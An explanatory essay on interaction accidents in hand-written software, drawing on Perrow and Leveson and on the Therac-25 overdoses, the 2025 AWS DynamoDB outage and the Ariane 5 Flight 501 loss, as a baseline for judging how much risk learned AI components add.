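# Interaction accidents in conventional software, and how much learned components add to them

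## What an interaction accident is, and what a baseline must measure

An interaction accident is a harm or loss that arises from how the parts of a system work together. It can happen even when no part has broken or departed from what its designers specified. Software has a long record of such accidents, including the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and two pricing programs that drove a biology book to $23.7 million. In each case, people had written the software by hand, as fixed rules. Engineers now also build systems around parts trained on data, and writers on AI risk have begun to apply the theory of interaction accidents to these systems. To judge how much the trained parts add, one has to know how many such accidents hand-written software produces without them.

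The more familiar kind of accident starts with a component failure, in which a part stops doing what its specification requires. A room with a heater and a motorised window shows the difference. The heater switches on whenever the room is below 23°C, and the window opens whenever the room is above 22°C. On a January morning, the heater warms the room past 22°C, the window opens, and the cold air keeps the temperature below 23°C, so the heater runs until evening. The owner gets a large gas bill even though both devices work as their manuals describe. If the heater's thermostat had jammed in the "on" position, the bill might have been just as large, but that would be a component failure. Replacing the thermostat would fix that failure but not the overlap between the two settings.

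### Perrow's two dimensions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who advised a presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One of the two dimensions he used to describe systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984) is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not expect. Linear interactions, by contrast, follow the planned sequence or are at least easy to see. One of his cases is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where a tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and ran through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed this path, which existed because the rooms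 were next to each other.

Tight coupling, Perrow's other dimension, means that one part's behaviour affects others quickly, with little slack to intervene. Processes cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in beforehand. A system can have either property without the other. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, gives a dam as an example of a tightly coupled but linear system, where a failure in one part brings down others but nobody is puzzled about what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

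Software bugs alone do not have this effect. At the start of 2000, date errors disrupted cash machines, credit card systems and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

He uses "normal" to mean inevitable, given how the system is built. He says the word does not refer to frequency, and he calls system accidents (his term for this kind) uncommon, even rare. Both dimensions are also matters of degree, since linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems. The theory therefore ranks systems by their vulnerability but does not estimate accidents per year, which a baseline must do.

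Even the ranking is hard to carry out. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, called Perrow's concepts ill-defined, and Perrow offers no procedure for scoring a plant. The best evidence that they can be measured comes from oil refineries. Frederick Wolf built an index of refinery complexity from the number of process units, links and nodes. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports that Wolf found more accidental releases, fires and explosions where complexity was high and coupling tight. The evidence for computer systems is weaker. Sammarco took 15 measures from a model of a light-control system's requirements, and five of them correlated with 32 people's impressions of how predictable, observable and usable the system was in simulation. The study did not measure accidents. A baseline that counts accidents doesn't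 need a complexity score, but someone must still decide which accidents to count.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow's accidents begin with failures, however small. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, dropped that condition. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she retells an accident at a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did so. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the reactor's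 contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson finds no component failure in this accident. The gearbox was presumably low on oil, which might count as a failure, but that does not overheat a reactor. The damage came from the rule that the computer should hold the controls still, which was sensible most of the time but dangerous just after the catalyst had been added. A more reliable computer would not have prevented the damage, because it would have followed the same rule.

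Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can establish it for a single valve on a bench. Safety is a property of the whole plant, and Leveson regards statements about the safety of a valve as meaningless until one knows what the valve is connected to. The confusion of reliability with safety has carried over to AI systems, where *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes many approaches for treating better functioning as if it were safety.

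### Conventional, deterministic, specified, learned

To say that a part failed, one needs a specification of which outputs are correct for which inputs and what the part assumes about its surroundings. Whether the part failed can depend on which specification one consults. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software mistook a brief false signal from sensors in the unfolding landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that the legs and the software both performed correctly. But Leveson's earlier account, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, mentions a requirement that the flight software protect against premature touchdown signals. The requirements did not describe the signals that unfolding legs produce, so the software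 violated the general requirement while meeting the detailed ones. If nobody wrote a specification, the question of whether a part failed may have no answer.

Conventional software means programs whose behaviour people wrote as explicit rules. A learned component is a part, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input, internal state and timing are the same. Conventional software is not always deterministic and specified, and learned components sometimes are.

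Conventional software can lack a specification, and it can be nondeterministic. A shop's stock-control script may be deterministic and have no specification. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that specifications are often an afterthought even in safety-critical software. A lottery program that draws its numbers from electrical noise can have a thorough specification, but it is not deterministic. Once a network's training has stopped and its internal numbers are fixed, it will give the same photograph the same label every time, provided the computer does the sums in the same order. Some networks do vary from run to run, because their operators add random choices or because parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order, but conventional programs can vary for the same reasons. Randomness is therefore a poor way to tell the two kinds of software apart, and an accident that involves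 a learned component may have nothing to do with randomness inside that component.

### What can be charged to learning

Perrow's theory is now a common starting point for arguments about AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on it to argue that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents from unforeseen interactions even when each component appears to work as intended. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it also describes the English chemical reactor, which had no learned component. Because the argument applies to systems with and without learned components, it cannot show that either kind is worse. If conventional software already produces interaction accidents at some rate, only the difference between that rate and the rate with learned components can be attributed to learning. That difference might be large, small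 or negative.

A hypothetical parcel company runs two types of sorting machine that do the same job in similar depots. One type reads labels using rules written by programmers, and the other uses a trained neural network. Exposure is the amount of use over which the company counts accidents, measured here in machine-years.

| | Conventional machines | Machines with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
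| Exposure (machine-years) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Interaction accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Accidents from component failure | 40 | 4 |
| Interaction accidents per 1,000 machine-years | 1 | 2 |
| Interaction accidents as a share of all accidents | 20% | 50% |

A rate is accidents per unit of exposure, so the baseline is 1 interaction accident per 1,000 machine-years and the rate with learned components is 2. Dividing the learned rate by the baseline gives a rate ratio of 2, and subtracting the baseline instead gives a marginal increase of 1 accident per 1,000 machine-years. At the baseline rate, the company should have expected about two of the four interaction accidents on the newer machines. Chance also matters with counts this small, and a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 7.

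A share is the fraction of known accidents that are of one kind, and it can be a misleading guide to the rate. In the table, the share of interaction accidents rises from 20% to 50%, partly because component failures became rarer. If the newer machines had produced two accidents of each kind, the share would still be 50%, but the rate ratio would be 1. Someone who saw only the shares would then wrongly report an increase in interaction accidents. The shares also don't show that the newer machines in the table have fewer accidents overall, 4 per 1,000 machine-years against 5.

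The choice of exposure measure can determine how safe a system appears. Researchers who studied "high reliability organizations", such as the crews of aircraft carriers, proposed identifying them by how many times they could have failed catastrophically but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that in dangerous work one can imagine a failure every second, so an organisation with daily deaths would still pass the test. They propose using accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation instead. By that measure, carrier landings, a standard example of high reliability, have a rather poor record. The same problem arises in software, where a service that answers a billion requests a day will look very safe per request even if it harms many users each year.

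Famous accidents can't give us an accident rate, because they don't show how many similar systems ran without an accident. Leveson's spacecraft study covers five accidents, and in most of them, she writes, the components met their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. That is a share of accidents chosen because software played some part in them, and the study leaves out missions that flew successfully with similar software. *Accidents, Normal* makes the same complaint about accident inquiries in general. Investigators find conditions A and B at the wrecked plant and blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. Perrow's example is Bhopal, the Indian city where a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for such a disaster for decades, but it has happened only once.

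Accidents also become famous for the harm they do, whatever their mechanism. Perrow does not class Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle or the Exxon Valdez as true system accidents; he attributes all four to large, avoidable mistakes. A list of notorious disasters could therefore be misleading about what share of accidents are interaction accidents, as well as how often they happen.

Even a fuller count is of little use without exposure data. Sammarco reports 11 recorded computer-related mining incidents in the United States and 71 in Australia between 1995 and 2001. Australian mines may have been more dangerous, more heavily computerised, or more willing to report incidents. To tell which, one would have to know how many computer-controlled machines ran in each country, for how many hours, and what each country's inspectors counted as an incident.

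## Timing and shared memory: the Therac-25 overdoses

Unlike most notorious software accidents, the Therac-25 overdoses happened among a known number of machines, so one can calculate a rough accident rate. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, built the machine to treat cancer with radiation, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Two separate software faults caused three of the overdoses, and nobody has established what caused the rest.

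### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons, which reach shallow tissue, or with X-rays, which go deeper. In electron mode, magnets spread the electron beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the electron beam needed about 100 times as much current as in electron mode.

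The scanning magnets, the target and the filter sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to bring the right equipment into the beam's path. The turntable also had a position with a mirror and a light, which showed the operator where the beam would strike. The beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The basic hazard was that the machine could produce the strong beam with no target or filter in its path.

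Makers of radiation therapy machines had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to keep the beam off unless the right equipment was in place. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

### The eight-second edit

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to give a man 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200.) She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor back up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed return several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". She pressed P, for "proceed", and it happened again. Later simulations suggested the man had received 16,500 to 25,000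 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre wide. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The software ran several tasks at the same time, and they communicated by reading and writing the same places in memory. A keyboard task handled what the operator typed, a turntable task moved the equipment, and a beam task set the beam. The overdose came about as follows:

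1. The operator types "x" and reaches the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the mode in shared memory and sets a flag to record that data entry is complete.
2. The beam task reads the mode, loads the settings for an X-ray beam, and starts to set the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e", and returns to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the new mode.
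4. The turntable task reads the new mode and moves the electron equipment into place.
5. The beam task does not detect the edit. It sets the magnets one after another and runs a delay routine for each. The routine looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off at the end of its first run. Edits made while the task is setting the later magnets therefore go unnoticed.
6. The beam task finishes with the magnets, finds that data entry is complete, and moves on to the next stage. It never reads the mode again.

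The machine was now ready to fire the strong beam used for X-rays through the equipment meant for electrons, while the screen showed an "e". Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that would have caught the mismatch.

A fault like this is called a race condition. The result depends on the order in which two or more processes use something they share, and nothing forces them into a safe order. Two cash machines can have the same problem if both read a balance of $100 before either has recorded a withdrawal. Each pays out $80, and the account is $60 overdrawn.

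The program was still deterministic, because the same keystrokes at the same speed gave the same result. But AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the first accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the operator's steps with her and found that typing speed mattered. With practice, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not produce it until Hager told him to type faster. A slow, careful test was unlikely to reveal this fault, which was most likely to appear when an experienced operator worked quickly.

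### A counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, an operator at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, moved the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position. When he turned on the beam, it fired at full energy with the mirror still in its path. The operator saw no dose on the display and pressed P to proceed. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications of the overdose.

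While the machine waited for the setup to finish, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a number in shared memory on each pass. If the number was not zero, a separate safety task checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong. If the number was zero, the safety task skipped the check. The programmer had stored the number in one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brought it back to 0, so the safety task skipped its check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command exactly when the number was 0. AECL fixed this by having the routine write a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

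Leveson and Turner also class this as a type of race condition, because a command given slightly earlier or later would have done no harm. The fault was in a different part of the program from the editing fault that caused the Tyler deaths, and correcting that fault would not have removed this one.

### The parts around the faults

Neither fault could have hurt anyone on a machine with the older kind of protection. AECL had taken some of the Therac-25's routines from the Therac-20, an earlier model it had developed with the French company CGR. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the editing fault in his own Therac-20. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then stopped for months. The students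 made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses because of the same fault as in Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but the circuits directly explain why nobody in Chicago was hurt.

The Tyler operator might still have stopped after the first dose if the machine had shown her what had happened. "Malfunction 54" was one of 64 numbered messages, and the operator's manual explained none of them. A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose that was either too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995), AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development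 work. The dose display was also misleading. The beam was too intense for the chambers to measure correctly, so the display showed 6 of the 202 units she had requested, as if the patient had received almost nothing.

The machine also classified the malfunction as minor. It triggered a "pause", after which the operator could continue with a single keystroke, whereas a serious error required resetting the machine and entering everything again. Operators used that key routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator said her training had given her the impression that an overdose was virtually impossible. She could see into the shielded treatment room only by camera, and on the day of the first accident the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

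After an earlier overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL did neither. It suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed how the computer read the switches and reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

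Once the beam was on, it was too late for a person to help, and only a safeguard already in the machine could have limited the dose. This is tight coupling in Perrow's sense. After the Tyler overdoses, AECL planned changes that included a circuit to shut off the beam without relying on the software. It had not yet installed them when the second Yakima overdose occurred, and one of its managers said the changes would have prevented it. If the manager was right, they would have protected patients from the counter fault, which nobody had found when AECL drew them up.

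### Six overdoses on eleven machines

AECL had tried to calculate the chance of such errors in its safety analysis of March 1983. The analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it and combines their probabilities. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number, and they give no unit. If the wrong-mode figure is per treatment, eleven machines each giving 100 treatments a day, every day of the year, would select the wrong mode about once in 600 years.

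The figures were so low because AECL's analysis left out programming errors. It assumed that testing had reduced them and that the computer would fail only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as alpha particles. After changing the switches, AECL claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a woman at the Yakima hospital developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff considered her heating pad and her chemotherapy as possible causes. The hospital's physicist later cited AECL's claim as a reason the staff had not believed that the machine was at fault.

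A later analysis by AECL used a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for each type of software event, based on the software's past performance. For a machine in use 2,000 hours a year, that is one event of each type every five years. Leveson and Turner object that using the same rate for every type of software error is like using the same rate for every possible failure of a car. In her 2017 retrospective, Leveson argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw causing a serious loss, because anyone who knew enough to do so could fix the flaw instead. Her argument is a good reason to distrust fault trees for software, but it doesn't rule out counting past accidents, which is all that a baseline requires.

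From June 1985 to January 1987 is about 19 months, and eleven machines over 19 months make a little over 17 machine-years. Six overdoses in that time come to 0.34 per machine-year, or about one every three years on each machine. Other reasonable choices give lower figures:

| What one counts | Overdoses | Machine-years | Overdoses per machine-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overdoses, June 1985 to January 1987 | 6 | 17.4 | 0.34 |
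| Only overdoses with an established software fault, same period | 3 | 17.4 | 0.17 |
| All overdoses, as if all eleven machines had run since January 1983 | 6 | 44 | 0.14 |

The figure of 0.34 is too high because the period it covers begins with the first known overdose and ends with the last, leaving out the time before and after. Some Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, and the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Not all eleven machines were in use that early, so 44 machine-years is an upper limit, and the rate for known overdoses on the original design is between 0.14 and 0.34. Even without the earlier years, counting the five gaps between the six accidents, rather than the accidents themselves, and dividing by 17.4 lowers the rate to 0.29.

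According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), the machines stayed in service after AECL fitted the safety devices that regulators required in 1987, and no more accidents were reported. Including those years would lower the average further, but they are a separate case because the machines by then had hardware interlocks.

Some accidents may be missing from the count, so the true rate may be higher. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The Yakima staff had recorded the 1985 burns as "cause unknown" and recognised them as an overdose only after the 1987 accident.

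The Therac-25's accident rate, whatever its exact value, applies to one unusually bad model. Leveson and Turner quote a medical physicist who wrote that accelerators had been remarkably free of serious radiation accidents until the Therac-25 overdoses, apart from a few in the 1960s. A baseline for radiotherapy software would have to include those safer machines.

### Whether the software had a specification to violate

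The accidents were unusual in cause as well as frequency. Leveson and Turner call them "fairly unique" because they involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a system state that nobody had provided for. The accident at the English chemical reactor, where the computer held the controls still at the wrong moment, as programmed, is closer to the usual pattern.

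It is also hard to say what the Therac-25's code should have been checked against. One person wrote the software over several years in assembly language, which is close to the computer's own instructions, starting from the program for the older Therac-6. In 1986, an FDA reviewer complained that AECL appeared to lack documentation on software specifications and a software test plan. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

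A radiotherapy machine that gives a patient 100 times the prescribed dose has failed, whether or not a document prohibits it. If the whole program counts as one part, that part failed, and the overdoses were component failures that the missing interlocks allowed to reach patients. If each task counts as a part, the Tyler accidents look more like interaction accidents. The turntable task followed the operator's latest entry, and the beam task loaded the right settings for the mode it had read. Each would have been harmless if the other had used the same entry. The edit-detection code was defective, but its purpose was to coordinate the tasks, so the defect lay in how they worked together.

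The counter is a more doubtful case because adding 1 to a byte that already holds 255 looks like an ordinary mistake in a single routine, although it did harm only because another task skipped a check when the value was zero. A strict count of interaction accidents might therefore include only the two Tyler overdoses, or 0.11 per machine-year over the same 19 months. Both of those patients died, and the program had no components trained on data.

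### The same mechanism at Amazon

Race conditions also occur in systems that large teams have built with reliability in mind, so the Therac-25 overdoses may not be due only to a lone programmer and the poor software practices of the 1970s. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents computers and databases to other companies. The trade publication InfoQ (2025) reported that on 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, led to an outage that affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region.

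Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the company kept DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for distributing traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently in separate locations to put the latest plan into effect. AWS ran three so that updates would continue if one failed.

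Shortly before midnight on 19 October, one Enactor was applying a plan unusually slowly. At the start, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through its list of records, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them. The faster Enactor then began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the slower Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and, without repeating its check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted the old plan, now in use, and every address disappeared from the record. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

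In Tyler, the beam task read the mode once and relied on that reading for eight seconds while the operator changed the mode. Amazon's slower Enactor likewise relied on a single check after its result was out of date. The race at Amazon, however, arose from a safety measure, which was to run more than one Enactor. A single Enactor would have had no other copy to race against, but its failure could have stopped the updates altogether.

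Engineers restored the DNS records after a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on many of them, and it could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before the renewals finished, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system. New virtual machines then started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks failed on them even when the underlying equipment was healthy, and the system responded by taking working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic response.

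AWS calls the race a latent defect and an unlikely interaction, and it describes no learned component in the sequence. It doesn't say how many plans the Enactors had applied safely before that night, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the outage. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

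## An old assumption in a new setting: the first Ariane 5

In Tyler and at Amazon, a program relied on information that went out of date while the program was running. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, it was an assumption about the flight path that was out of date, which engineers had made about ten years earlier for the Ariane 4. The rocket took off on 4 June 1996, and about 40 seconds into the launch sequence it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a calculation that the rocket did not need.

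### A number too large for 16 bits

Two inertial reference units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Each had its own sensors and computer, and their hardware and software were identical. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The rocket's main computer used the active unit's data to steer, swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. If the active unit failed, the main computer was supposed to switch to the backup.

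Before lift-off, each unit must calculate which way is down and which way is north, a process called alignment. The calculation depends on the rocket standing still in a known place. Once the rocket moves, the alignment routine treats the movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless. On Ariane 5, the units entered flight mode 3 seconds before the command to ignite the main engine, but the routine kept running for another 50 seconds. Lift-off came about 7 seconds after the ignition command, so the routine ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight.

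The alignment software calculated a number called the "horizontal bias", which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and indicated how precise the alignment was. It calculated the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold fractions and extremely large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grew in proportion to velocity and reached 10,000 (an invented figure) at some point in an Ariane 4 flight, it would reach 50,000 at the same point on Ariane 5, which is too large for the 16-bit integer.

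When the Therac-25's counter outgrew its byte, it went back to zero and nothing in the machine reacted, whereas Ariane's computer detected the overflow and raised an exception, a signal that an operation cannot finish normally. This conversion had no code of its own to handle an exception, so a general rule required the unit to report a failure, store a record of the circumstances, and shut down its processor. The backup did this 36.7 seconds after the ignition command. The active unit, running the same software, followed about 0.05 seconds later, and the main computer had no working backup to switch to.

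The active unit's last output was a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer calculated that the rocket had swung off course, although it had not. To correct the error, it turned the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's nozzle, as far as they would go. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the boosters separated under the load. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

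Lions's Board recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad and read their memories. It also ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory, and the same sequence of events occurred. Both units had been in working order when they shut down. The Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. The horizontal bias was of no use after lift-off, so the rocket might well have survived if the software had ignored the error.

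### Decisions made for Ariane 4

The alignment routine ran on after lift-off because earlier Arianes needed a way to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 4's units entered flight mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown, and at 5 seconds the launcher started operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between these points, a normal realignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the launch window might close before then. Engineers kept the routine going for 50 seconds so that the ground equipment had time to take back control and the countdown could restart without a full realignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that nobody wanted to change a program that worked well on Ariane 4.

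The designers had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the computer, so they did not protect every conversion. They examined each operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables that might overflow, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Ariane 4 never flew a trajectory on which the horizontal bias could reach the limit while the routine was running.

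It is less clear how careful this reasoning was. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the analysis correct for Ariane 4. Lions's Board, however, found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The source code also contained no reference to a justification for leaving the variables unprotected. An engineer reading it years later would have seen the unprotected conversion but not the assumption about Ariane 4's flight path on which its safety depended.

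The rule to shut down also made sense for random hardware failures, which Ariane's engineers were used to guarding against. If a part breaks in one unit, it is sensible to stop that unit and use the other, which is unlikely to break at the same moment. The supplier of the units followed this rule because the specification required the processor to stop after any exception.

The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so the supplier had no requirement to meet for the new flight path and no reason to test for it. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it artificial acceleration signals. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the problem.

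The project had a second opportunity when it simulated complete flights, using much of the real equipment. It originally planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models because it considered the units already qualified and doubted that artificial signals would be precise enough to test the navigation software. A model could also imitate breakdowns that engineers could not produce in real equipment. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but objected that a system test should also show whether the whole system works for its particular purpose, which earlier use on Ariane 4 could not show.

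Flight 501 is a clearer interaction accident than the Therac-25 overdoses. The inertial units did what their specification required, including shutting down, and the Board found no related weakness elsewhere in the flight control system. As at the English chemical plant, a replacement built to the same specification would have done the same thing.

### Three readings of the same accident

The Board concluded that the accident resulted from "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system, which reviews and tests had not caught. It recommended presuming software faulty until shown to be correct, and criticized the opposite view. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the inertial reference units from shutting down their processors when they detected a fault, and test their electronics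 with real trajectories.

Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, accepted the sequence of events but not the diagnosis. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) argues that the programmers made no mistake. The range of the horizontal bias depends on how fast the rocket moves. Programmers cannot decide that range, so the designers of the whole system had to supply it, and nobody did. Le Lann argues that if a custom chip had performed the conversion, with the same 16 bits for the result, the rocket would have crashed in the same way and the Board would have blamed a hardware error. He attributes the failure in both cases to system engineering. The project had not established what Ariane 5 required of its parts, and it had sized and combined them without checking that they would meet those requirements together.

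He also criticizes the Board for describing the rocket's duplicated equipment as considerable redundancy. He writes that any number of identical copies will all fail once something triggers a design fault they share. Suppose each of two units has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random hardware failure during a flight, independently of the other. Both will then fail on about one flight in a million. If their shared software also has a fault that stops both units on one flight in 10,000, the pair will fail about 100 times as often as it would from random hardware failures alone. Adding a third identical unit would make almost no difference, because the same fault would stop it too.

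Le Lann proposes proving mathematically, before anyone builds the parts, that the design meets its requirements. If that is not possible, he wants the backups to differ from one another. However, a proof can only cover stated requirements, and the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements. Le Lann replies that his method would have forced the client to give the range of velocities for Ariane 5. If so, asking for that range would have saved the rocket, and the project could have done so without attempting a proof.

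He also disagrees with the Board less than he suggests. Its recommendations include testing the complete system with real equipment, putting trajectory data into specifications, and clarifying the partners' responsibilities, although he complains that they deal almost exclusively with software engineering. The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the error. The label still matters to anyone counting accidents, because a database that lists Flight 501 as a "software error" would hide that the software met the specification its supplier had received.

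Jézéquel and Meyer propose a third reading, that the project reused software without stating precisely what conditions the software needed. They recommend that programmers attach a "contract" to every reused routine. Part of a contract is a precondition, which states what must be true before another part of the program may call the routine. Here the precondition would have been that the horizontal bias does not exceed a stated maximum. Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, lets programmers write such conditions into the code, where the computer can check them.

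Jézéquel and Meyer think the contract would probably have prevented the crash. The computer might have caught the error by checking the contract during tests. It could also have checked it in flight, but they doubt that the mission's performance limits would have allowed that. They expect the most from human reviewers, who would have checked each contract and seen that Ariane 5 did not satisfy this one.

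The software engineer Ken Garlington doubted each step. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he points out that the article's sample contract starts from an integer, whereas the conversion that failed started from a floating-point number, so the overflow would have happened before the computer reached the check. The sample also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would have overflowed too. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that people can get contracts wrong too.

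Garlington's objection about information is harder to answer. A reviewer at the supplier who read that the bias must stay below 32,767 would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to know that the rocket would break this limit, and the specification did not include the trajectory. A reviewer from the company responsible for the whole rocket could have obtained it, but that company had taken part in the decision to omit it. Checks during testing would not have helped either, because no test combined the real unit with the new trajectory. Garlington notes that a test that did would have exposed the fault without any contracts in the code.

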